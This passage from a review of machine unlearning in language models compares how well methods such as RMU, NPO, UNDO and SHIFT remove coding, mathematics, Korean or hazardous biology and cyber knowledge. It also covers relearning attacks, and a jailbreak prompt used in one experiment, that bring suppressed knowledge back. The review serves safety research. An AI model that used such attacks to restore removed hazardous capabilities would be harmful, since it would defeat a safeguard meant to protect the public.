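| Original model | 69.3% | 56.6% | 74.4% |
| RMU | 20.6% | 15.9% | 74.6% |
| One subtraction, outside data | 1.9% | 1.3% | 65.2% |
| Repeated subtraction, model's own data | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The model lost essentially all its ability to pass these coding tests and an eighth of its mathematics score. A single subtraction with outside data did almost as well, so using the model's own data and repeating the subtraction added little here. RMU left much more coding ability but did not measurably harm mathematics.

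Removing the last part of a skill may do the most damage to a model's other abilities. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) applies subtraction to image models. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23 points on the unwanted task and by only 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tests. In a related set of runs, raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowered accuracy by another 8 points on the unwanted task and by about 25 points on each control.

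The GSM8K score probably understates the damage to mathematics, because the method includes practice on GSM8K problems. Before that practice, the first subtraction had lowered the score by 15 points to 59.6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B, coding fell from 52.6% to zero while GSM8K rose from 37.6% to 44.1%. The practice is the more likely cause of that rise, since removing coding is unlikely to have improved the model's mathematics. The method included no such practice for skills outside the retain set.

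Training on mathematics also brought back some coding ability. In Llama, it raised the MBPP score from 5.3% to 10.6% before the final subtraction removed that gain. The effect was larger when the researchers tried to remove the ability to pick out people's names in a text. Three subtractions, with repairs in between, cut the score for names from 0.54 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on four other categories, such as places and dates, then raised it to 0.32. Since this training wasn't meant to teach names, some of the skill had evidently only been suppressed.

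### What a mathematics retain set leaves untested

In the coding experiment, the researchers tested retained abilities only with GSM8K, whereas Li and colleagues also used MMLU. A model that still solves GSM8K's school math problems might have lost the ability to follow instructions, write a letter or answer questions about history. The abilities most at risk are probably those that resemble coding, such as filling in a table, writing a spreadsheet formula or keeping to a strict format.

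The tests of the removed skill are narrow too. A score of zero on MBPP+ doesn't show whether the model can still write Java, find a bug or explain what a program does. The model may even know how to solve the MBPP+ problems but no longer produce valid Python. Asking it to choose a program's correct output from four options would help tell these cases apart.

### Multiple-choice and written answers

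The answer format used in a test can reverse its conclusion about whether unlearning worked. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027, first released in October 2025) compared twelve methods of removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The study used both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with a second model checking the written answers against the correct ones. Before unlearning, 70% of the model's written answers contained the correct answer.

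After NPO and RMU, the model did about equally badly on the multiple-choice questions. When it had to write out an answer, it was still correct 16% of the time after RMU but only 2% after NPO. One of the printed examples shows that NPO's lower score was partly due to nonsense output. Asked about a risk of synthesising viruses, the NPO model wrote "@nate" over and over. NPO had lowered the model's scores for all four answer letters, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order.

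Methods that train a model to decline to answer did worst on multiple choice, presumably because a model can learn to write "I don't know" and still pick the right letter. But one of them, IDK+AP, reduced correct written answers to 7%.

The format matters even more for abilities the model should keep. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. IFEval, in the last row, tests whether a model follows instructions.

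| Test | Format | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (should be low) | multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| MMLU | multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K | written | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | written | 14% | 45% |

The two models score almost the same on the multiple-choice tests. But the NPO model can't write a correct solution to a single school problem, even though it still chooses the right answer to half the MathQA problems. NPO mostly broke the model's writing, but the GSM8K score alone could make it look as if NPO had removed mathematics. Any experiment that measures a lost skill only through written answers could mislead in the same way, including the removal of coding in *Reveal and Release*.

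RMU had the best overall balance in this study, but how well it works depends on the model and on what is being removed. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, scored models by multiplying how much hazardous knowledge they lost by how much of their above-chance MMLU score they kept. RMU raised this combined score from 0.28 to 0.40 in Mistral 7B but changed it by at most 0.01 in the other three models, which had 7 or 8 billion weights. Their variant of RMU's objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. If knowledge and toxicity need different objectives, skills may need their own.

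### Attempts on mathematics, and damage to coding

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to forget NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems. They used no retain set because the task had no well-defined one. They split the forgetting into a series of requests and trained the model on each in turn. The original model solved 80.1% of GSM8K and 9.0% of the harder MATH problems.

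Six rounds of gradient ascent (GradDiff without the retain term) reduced both the GSM8K and MATH scores to zero, even at the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step). At that rate, NPO lowered GSM8K only to 74.1% and raised MATH from 9% to 21.5%. The starting MATH score was surprisingly low for a model that solves four-fifths of GSM8K, so the rise may come from a change in how the model formatted its answers. At a learning rate ten times as high, NPO also destroyed both scores. A single round of gradient ascent at the lowest rate lowered GSM8K only to 73.3% and MATH to 6.2%.

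The reported scores for these runs cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether other abilities survived, and a related experiment gives reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues made another model, Yi-6B, forget program code and abstracts of scientific papers. Six rounds of gradient ascent cut its score on the GSM8K mathematics test from 39.6% to 5.8%, while its score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell only from 73.1% to 69.1%. Evidently, this kind of training can severely damage written mathematics even when the model is meant to forget something else.

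A retain term helps preserve other skills, but it can also prevent the forgetting. With ordinary training on retain data included, Yi-6B still scored 37.8% on GSM8K after six rounds, but its accuracy at predicting the text it was meant to forget fell only from 78.9% to 77.0%. After 100 rounds at a low learning rate, the model had forgotten essentially nothing. At a rate less than twice as high, it could predict only 3.6% of the forget text and 3.1% of the retain text. A setting between those two may remove the target and spare the rest, but the range looks narrow.

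Coding skill can also be damaged when researchers want to remove only particular programs. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (2025) describes attempts to make a Llama model with 7 billion weights forget some examples of hardware code, which describes electronic circuits. The original model solved 49% of the test problems. After gradient ascent, it solved 40% when the examples to be forgotten were a tenth of the data, 26% when they were a fifth and 3% when they were three-tenths. With the paper's own method, which protects the syntax of the language, the model still solved 44% when they were three-tenths. Much of the damage therefore probably came from unlearning syntax that all the programs shared.

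Work that deliberately targets a skill is less common. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete, by Cheng and Amiri, as the first framework for removing a skill from models that use external tools, where the skill is the ability to use a particular tool.

### Models that reason step by step

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Unwanted information can appear in that chain even if the final answer leaves it out, so researchers try to remove it from both. R²MU, the method in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), disturbs the model's internal activity throughout the chain. It is also meant to preserve the model's reasoning skills.

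Later papers found that R²MU often failed to preserve general reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that models treated with R²MU could not reason coherently on at least 95% of the prompts in the forget set. The method is partly meant to cause failure on those prompts, so this result alone doesn't show that it damaged other abilities. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence from models that handle both images and text. R²MU severely damaged their general reasoning, and they often repeated "wait" or "thinking" without making progress. The other weight-changing methods in the comparison also lowered reasoning scores on every part of the test. Both papers promote rival methods, so R²MU may not have been tuned as well as it could have been.

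All three papers aimed to preserve the models' reasoning, so the damage they report was accidental. It suggests that deliberately stopping a model from reasoning in writing would be easy. The underlying ability might survive, as it might when pruning causes loops. Researchers could check by giving the model the first half of a correct solution and seeing whether it can complete the rest.

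## Forgotten skills compared with skills never learned

The strictest test of unlearning compares the altered model with one that never learned the skill, but few researchers can afford to train a second Llama or Qwen without code in its training data. In 2025, Lee and colleagues avoided this cost by training their own small models, some with a given skill and some without it. Their experiments are the clearest controlled test of whether unlearning removes a skill.

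### The models and their controls

All the models were scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2. For the language experiment, the researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean. Its control had the same design but was trained only on the English. For the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English web pages. For its control, the researchers replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English pages.

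A later paper, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), supports this choice of control. It defines unlearning a behaviour as making a model no better at that behaviour than one that never trained on any example of it.

The controls have small flaws. Educational web pages probably contain some multiplication, so the arithmetic control may have been trained on a little of it. The language control had half as much total training as the original model, which could affect how fast it learns something new.

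The choice of problems is a bigger concern. The multiplication and division problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 possible pairs to multiply, and the training data probably contained each pair many times. A model could do well by memorising the answers, so the test can't show whether it has learned to multiply. Korean is a better example of a skill, but the researchers measured it only by how well the model predicts Korean text. The original model wasn't good at English either. Its loss of 4.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 139, compared with roughly 12 for OPT-1.3B, though the comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

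### Suppressing the skill

Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original models. The table shows arithmetic accuracy after maximum entropy training and after representation misdirection (RMU).

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After maximum entropy | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

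Maximum entropy removed almost 99% of the target score and lowered the score on the retained operations by 9%. RMU removed less of the target score and lowered the retained score by 30%. Maximum entropy needed only ten training steps, which is a reason to suspect that it left most of the model unchanged.

Gradient difference could do about as well as maximum entropy, but only in a narrow range of learning rates. At a rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83% of the multiplication and division problems. At 0.000008, it solved only 1.5% of them but still solved 81.5% of the addition and subtraction problems. At 0.00002, it could hardly add or subtract.

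In the language experiment, maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. This is very close to the method's target, uniform guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which would give a loss of log 256,000, or about 12.45. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to 35.1, which means that the model gave the correct token far less probability than uniform guessing would. A model that had never read Korean would be unlikely to do so badly.

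This overshooting seems to be common. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, trained Llama 3.2 1B at five learning rates to forget TOFU's invented authors. NPO left the forgotten examples as familiar to the model as before at the lowest rate, and made them less familiar than unseen text at the highest. Luong and Chen argue that the objectives of such methods don't make them stop at the level of a model never trained on the examples. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also compares unlearned models with one retrained without the invented authors. After gradient ascent or NPO, models' outputs differed from the retrained model's by 0.7 to 1.2 on the paper's scale, compared with about 0.1 for methods that undo the training, such as subtracting a task vector.

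### Matching the control's outputs

Lee and colleagues then asked what would happen if unlearning produced exactly the right outputs. They took the original model and trained it to give the same probabilities as the control on all the training text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and the two models are the student and the teacher. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

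KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" the control gives 56 a probability of 10% and some other token 90%, while the original model has these the other way round. The divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In both experiments it came close to zero. The researchers also trained a second student on the same outputs, starting from random weights, and it matched the control about as well.

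The researchers then tried to teach the forgotten skill to all three models. They trained each model for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. They repeated this at ten learning rates, tested the models every five steps and recorded the best score any of the ten runs had reached so far. This test is demanding because it represents an attacker who can try many settings and keep the most successful.

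At every learning rate, the original model that had learned to match the control regained the skill much faster than the control learned it. The student that started from random weights was about as slow as the control.

Lee and colleagues report in a post about the work that the control reached about 50% on multiplication and division under this attack. A score of 50% after relearning is therefore not evidence that a skill had survived.

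### Why equal outputs can hide different weights

A toy model with two weights shows how models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds. Suppose the output is *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*, where *w*₁ detects a pattern in the input and *w*₂ passes it on. A suppressed model has *w*₁ = 3, while a never-trained one has *w*₁ = 0.1. Both have *w*₂ = 0, so they output 0 for every input and can't be told apart by their outputs.

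Now train each of them to give 3 when *x* = 1, with a loss of ½(*y* − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step adds 0.1 × 3 × *w*₁ to *w*₂ and doesn't change *w*₁:

- suppressed model: *w*₂ becomes 0.9, so the output is 2.7
- never-trained model: *w*₂ becomes 0.03, so the output is 0.003

One training step takes the suppressed model 90% of the way because its detector was still there and only needed reconnecting, whereas the never-trained model must first learn a detector.

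Bruce Lee, the paper's lead author, explains the real result in much the same way in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. His explanation is that fine-tuning restores a suppressed skill quickly because reconnecting old machinery is easier than building new.

The student with random starting weights helps rule out two other explanations. Neither student matched the control perfectly, so some trace of the skill might have survived in the small remaining differences. But the random student had such differences too and still relearned slowly. It had also trained on both Korean and English text, so the control's shorter training can't explain why the control learned Korean slowly.

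A tester could therefore ask the matched model any question like those in its training, and even inspect the full probabilities behind each answer, and get nearly the same results as from the control. Only training the model further or examining the network's internals would reveal the skill.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly reports that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a model's internal activity even when its outputs look right. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that image classifiers' accuracy on unlearned examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on retained images alone. Both papers study the removal of particular examples rather than skills, so they support the general claim that unlearning can leave information hidden in a model more than the specific claim about arithmetic or Korean.

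### Copying the suppressed model into new weights

A developer who wants to remove a skill normally has no control to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used the suppressed models as teachers instead. They trained a student model with random starting weights to match each suppressed model's outputs, for as many steps as the original training. They compare the student to a pupil whose algebra teacher pretends not to know algebra, so the pupil won't learn it.

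The student still reads the Korean documents or the multiplication problems. But the teacher's predictions on them are close to uniform guesses, so imitating them doesn't teach the student to predict Korean. Nobody has to find and label all the Korean text before training the student.

The effects of all three unlearning methods lasted longer after this copying, and in some cases the students relearned the skill almost as slowly as the control. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The student may have learned some of the skill from that teacher's outputs.

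A skill can also leak through text that has no obvious connection to it. In another test, Lee and colleagues used a collection of simple children's stories to make a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. A student trained on that model's outputs easily relearned the skill. In a similar setting, filtering the unwanted examples out of the student's training data did not help, because the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories carried enough information about the skill. Filtering did work for Korean and English, which appear in very different contexts.

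In their example of such a leak, a teacher model has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret. When a harmless sentence about the public one reaches the name of the city, the teacher gives some probability to both cities, so a student that imitates those probabilities learns about both. An unwanted skill may leak in the same way if it shares contexts with a wanted one, as coding does with mathematics. Korean and multiplication are not hard tests of this, because Korean has its own script and the equations have their own symbols.

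A commenter on the post questioned whether the method differs much from filtering. They argued that RMU roughly teaches a model to produce noise when it detects unwanted text and to behave normally otherwise. Distilling that model would then amount to filtering the data with a hidden classifier, and training an explicit classifier on the same few labels might work better. One of the researchers replied that small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text are probably important, but they had not tested this. An experiment could settle the question fairly easily by giving both approaches the same labels and comparing how fast the resulting models relearn.

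### UNDO, a cheaper version

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. The researchers had expected distillation to be cheaper, and one of them suggested that the original models may have had too little training, which would make the comparison unflattering. To lower the cost, they developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

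1. Suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy, shrink all its weights and add some random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained task, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The second step changes the weights according to

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβ*N*

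where α sets the amount of damage, β sets the size of the noise, and *N* is a random value of the kind used to start training a new network. Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and α = 1 with β = 1 gives a completely new random model.

Take a weight of 0.050 in one of the feed-forward matrices of the arithmetic model. At that matrix's size, *N* lies between about −0.040 and 0.040. Suppose it is 0.030. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which the researchers used in their main comparison, the new weight is

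0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.030 = 0.0200 + 0.0018 = 0.0218

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weights. This fits the findings that α mattered much more than β and that β values below 1 often worked as well or better. Shrinking alone keeps the sign of every weight and the ratios between them, so the old pattern remains at a smaller scale. Shrinking presumably works because the repair then adds new structure that is large compared with what is left, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

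### What durability costs

To measure how well UNDO worked, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale from the merely suppressed model to the control:

robustness = (*P*_UNDO − *P*_suppressed) / (*P*_control − *P*_suppressed)

Here *P* is performance on the forgotten skill after relearning. If a suppressed model returned to 90%, the control reached 50% and the UNDO model reached 70%, the robustness would be (70 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.5.

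More damage made the removal last longer and the repair take longer. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, robustness improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. Very roughly, reaching half of the control's robustness took 30% of the compute needed to train the control. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO at its strongest setting matched the control's robustness with 60–80% of that compute, while using labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

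These savings may be smaller than they look. The researchers count training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the compute unless the developer had stored the teacher's outputs. This is in addition to the compute used to train the original model. The saving in labels is more convincing, since retraining from scratch would require finding every relevant document.

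The critic who compared the method with filtering called the UNDO results "underwhelming", having hoped for near-perfect removal with about 1% of the original training compute. The researchers replied that no such trade-off between compute and durability had existed before, and that developers may have faster ways to distil. A light application of UNDO could also serve as a low-compute trial before a full distillation, a use the critic conceded was valuable.

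Both sides thought that more targeted damage might reduce the repair needed. UNDO shrinks the weights for English as much as those for Korean, and most of the repair goes into restoring English. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports targeting with evidence from several unlearning methods. It reports that the overall distance the weights move is a poor predictor of whether knowledge will return, because random or destructive changes also move them far. A better predictor is whether the changes fall on the weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set.

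Targeting requires knowing where in the network a skill is. One of the researchers expects targeting to work best for facts, which seem to depend on specific parts of a network, and worst for broad abilities such as deception. Arithmetic probably falls in between. The weights that MathNeuro selects would be natural targets, although many of them appear to be about as important for reading as an average weight.

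### UNDO against rival methods

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with ordinary unlearning and with three methods meant to resist relearning or to unlearn by distillation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs. RepNoise disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. UNDIAL uses distillation, as UNDO does, but doesn't damage the weights first. The researchers measured retained and forgotten skills immediately after unlearning, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500.

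Before relearning, gradient difference and maximum entropy scored well on retained skills and low on forgotten ones, but this advantage disappeared quickly once relearning began. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated considerably under the stronger attacks. UNDO had the best balance of the two scores in both experiments, including after 500 steps of relearning, and came close to the control. UNDIAL did not keep up, which suggests that distillation alone isn't enough if the student keeps the old weights, just as it wasn't enough when the original model imitated the control.

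However, UNDO used more compute than the ordinary methods. With α = 0.6, it needed about 35% of the original training data to repair the language model and 20% to repair the arithmetic model. The ordinary methods trained for at most 500 steps, and maximum entropy trained for only ten steps on arithmetic. UNDO's lead therefore shows that extra compute can make unlearning more durable, but not that UNDO would still lead if every method used the same amount.

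Later evidence also suggests that SAM is weak. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that on larger models SAM slightly reduced how much knowledge returned, but inconsistently and often at the expense of other abilities. The paper promotes its own method, and it tests the removal of facts and hazardous knowledge.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

UNDO did less well when Lee and colleagues moved from their own small models to Google's Gemma 2 2B and tried to remove the biological and cyber knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. They suppressed the knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise. The knowledge then returned more slowly in every setting, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and competing methods balanced durable removal and general ability about as well.

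The researchers couldn't use stronger damage because they couldn't repair it. The table shows Gemma's MMLU score after the repair and how much of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing it had lost.

| α | MMLU | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% | none |
| 0.25 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 100% |

Gemma lost all its measurable general knowledge at the setting that had worked well in the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training. Google had trained Gemma on 2 trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues repaired it with 300 million, or 0.015% as many. If a larger model needs the same share of its original data as the small ones did, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. They also lacked Google's original data, and their substitute may have covered less. Their explanation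 is plausible, but nobody will know whether a properly repaired Gemma would permanently lose the hazardous knowledge until someone with enough compute tries it.

This experiment also showed that the results depended on the attack. The researchers varied the mixture of training data, the length of the text and the learning rate, and in some attacks they shrank the weights by 5% before retraining. RepNoise resisted some of the other attacks but was much more vulnerable to those that shrank the weights.

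### Whether lasting removal can be cheap

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee concludes that it may be impossible to remove a skill from a finished model permanently with little compute. Networks learn weights that help with prediction, and those weights support many abilities at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of the network's structure. Lee considers enough damage to the weights necessary but not sufficient, since the amount required probably depends on the model, its training and the skill.

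Experiments on two small models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Several low-compute methods failed, and even perfect outputs were not enough when the model kept its old weights, but this doesn't show that every low-compute change to the weights must fail. A method that passes the same relearning test with 1% of the compute would refute the claim, and targeted damage is the obvious candidate.

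Lee is more hopeful about distillation that developers would do anyway. They often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and suppressing a skill in the large model first would add little to the cost. The essay cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated outputs, but only if both started from the same weights. A new small model would avoid this problem, but an UNDO student might not, because it is a damaged copy of its teacher. This could be one reason light damage gives only partial protection.

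No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on a skill in a larger model. The closest later work is SHIFT, the method that Luong and Chen tested on facts. Like UNDO, SHIFT shrinks the weights and then repairs them, but it shrinks them towards the model as it was before the fine-tuning that taught it the unwanted facts. Brief training on the retain set then restores what that data supports.

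In an idealised case where outputs change linearly with the weights, shrinking the fine-tuning change and then repairing the model moves it a fixed fraction ρ of the way towards the never-trained control, which is fine-tuned only on the retained data. Suppose fine-tuning on all the data moved a weight from 0.050 to 0.070, and fine-tuning on the retained data alone would have moved it to 0.062. With ρ = ½, shrinking takes the weight back to 0.060 and the repair raises it to 0.066, halfway from 0.070 to 0.062. The weight has then changed by −0.004 overall, and doubling that change gives the control's value, 0.062, without training the control.

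Real models aren't linear, so SHIFT uses the shrunken model only to estimate how the control would answer. It trains the current model towards those estimates, then repeats. On Llama 3.2 1B, one such step predicted about 80% of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the control on the forgotten text. Across the TOFU tests, SHIFT came 3.7 times closer to the control on average than the next-best method, and it stayed close under relearning attacks.

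That is encouraging for facts that a model learned recently, but SHIFT needs a copy of the model from before it learned the target. For a skill like arithmetic or Korean, which a model learns gradually during its main training, the only copy without the skill may be unable to do much else either.

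## How quickly removed skills return, and whether facts return faster

Unlike Lee and colleagues' experiments on Korean and multiplication, most relearning tests have no never-trained control.

### The savings ratio

A simple ratio expresses the missing comparison:

savings ratio = steps to relearn the skill / steps to learn it from nothing

Suppose a model that has unlearned multiplication reaches 80% accuracy after 40 steps of retraining, while a never-trained control needs 400 steps on the same data. The ratio of retraining steps to control steps is 0.1, so what remained in the weights reduced the training needed by nine-tenths. If the control needed only 50 steps, the ratio would be 0.8, and the 40-step recovery would be weak evidence that anything had survived.

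The ratio means little unless both models have the same data, target score and choice of learning rates. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object to relearning speed as a test because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. They add that it gives misleading results for methods designed to make a model hard to retrain. A model treated with such a method could have a ratio above 1 and still contain the skill.

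### Relearning after pruning

Neither Pochinkov and Schoots nor Christ and colleagues retrained their pruned models to see whether coding or mathematics returned. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran such a test on a narrower skill, picking out names in news text, in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three older models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label people, places and organisations. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and other words, and pruned the top half.

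The table shows scores for all kinds of names, on a scale from 0 to 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

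DistilBERT recovered in two epochs, but its original fine-tuning had taken only three. Two epochs of about 15,000 sentences, in batches of eight, come to roughly 3,700 steps. If the model needed all three epochs to learn the task originally, the savings ratio would be about 0.67, but it may have needed fewer, which would make the ratio higher. A proper control would be a copy of DistilBERT with the same neurons pruned but no earlier training on names.

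The pruning wasn't selective either. DistilBERT's score fell by 95% on place names and by 96% on all names. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did over four times as much damage as pruning the place-name neurons. The experiment therefore shows recovery from broad damage more than the return of one skill. DistilGPT2 also ended above its starting score, so part of its improvement was a benefit of more training, not recovery.

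After retraining, some of the lost function reappeared in an earlier layer. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names were in DistilBERT's last layer and 14% were in layer 4. After retraining, the shares were 9% and 20%. One neuron in layer 5 first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight to a mixture of old and new words. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already represent something similar are primed to take over, though they caution that the link is loose. If this also holds for coding, pruning the most specialised neurons leaves in place the ones most likely to replace them.

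### A skill under a thin covering

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a skill seem to disappear. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in a small model they had trained to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. After this fine-tuning, it did badly when asked to count a's.

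Pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons for the opposite purpose, to remove skills. A linear readout could also recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the change from fine-tuning a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of a skill that still works. The change was most superficial after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, and higher rates sometimes altered the underlying calculation.

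Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 steps, but only 100 to 1,000 if its original training had also included plenty of practice on b's. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The savings ratio was therefore about 0.67 in the slow case and between 0.02 and 0.22 in the fast one. A skill hidden by the same kind of fine-tuning can thus return at very different speeds, depending on what else the model learned earlier.

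Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic version on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Only one of their procedures, which combined filtering with randomisation, brought twists down to the level of a control model that had never seen any. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for that procedure, at two learning rates, and for the control.

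| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, run 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, run 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, the models scored about the same on counting twists. By step 300, run 2 had reached a level the control reached only by step 3,000, which suggests a savings ratio of about 0.1. But the researchers measured at only a few points, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.01 or close to 1.

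The percentages are noisy too. Nearly all the figures in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and a single story would shift it by about 6 points. The loss curves are firmer evidence. The models that had once written twists got much better at predicting stories with twists within 30 to 300 steps, and the controls never matched them.

### Mathematics and code after unlearning

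Xu and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B forget a collection of mathematics problems, then briefly retrained it on the same problems. The table shows how its GSM8K score, originally 80.1%, changed when they used gradient ascent for the forgetting step. Learning rates are relative to the lowest one they tried.

| Unlearning | Learning rate | GSM8K after unlearning | GSM8K after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
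| 1 round | lowest | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| 1 round | 2 × lowest | 30.2% | 77.6% |
| 6 rounds | lowest | 0% | 83.2% |
| 6 rounds | 10 × lowest | 0% | 1.1% |
| 100 rounds | 1.7 × lowest | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models scored zero after unlearning. One of them then did better on GSM8K than the original, while the other two stayed close to zero. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the skill can return. The model that recovered on GSM8K did not fully recover on the harder MATH problems, solving 5.1% of them compared with 9.0% originally.

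The experiment had no never-trained control, but a model ignorant of mathematics would be very unlikely to solve over three-quarters of GSM8K after such brief practice, so the savings ratio was almost certainly low.

The two models that didn't recover had probably suffered general damage, not just the loss of mathematics. Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B to forget GitHub code and scientific abstracts. After 100 rounds at the highest learning rate, it couldn't predict even the text it was meant to keep, and retraining didn't help.

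After gentler unlearning, Yi-6B's accuracy at predicting tokens in code and abstracts also fell to zero, from 78.9%. Rewording the input, adding a jailbreak prompt, giving five examples and storing the weights less precisely all left it at 0.03% or below, but this time retraining raised it to 78.2%.

Xu and colleagues also varied what they retrained this model on. The amounts in the table are relative to the size of the forget set, and the scores measure how well the model predicts the forgotten code and abstracts.

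| Amount of retraining text | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text should teach a model little about GitHub code, so the model's recovery to 65.7% is good evidence that much of the ability had survived. But this model had lost the ability to predict nearly all text, so the retraining may mainly have repaired its general use of language, with code returning as a side effect. The scores also combine code with abstracts, so code alone may have recovered less.

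One variant looked more durable. It changed only the weights with the most influence, lowering the score on forgotten text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised the score only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this seemingly irreversible, but they didn't try retraining the model on the forgotten text, which had worked fastest in the other experiment. The model also lost 14 points on the text it was meant to keep.

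### The held-out test for facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the need for a never-trained model, at least for facts. It relies on facts that reveal nothing about one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. The test has three steps:

1. Make the model unlearn a whole set of independent facts.
2. Retrain it on four-fifths of them.
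3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

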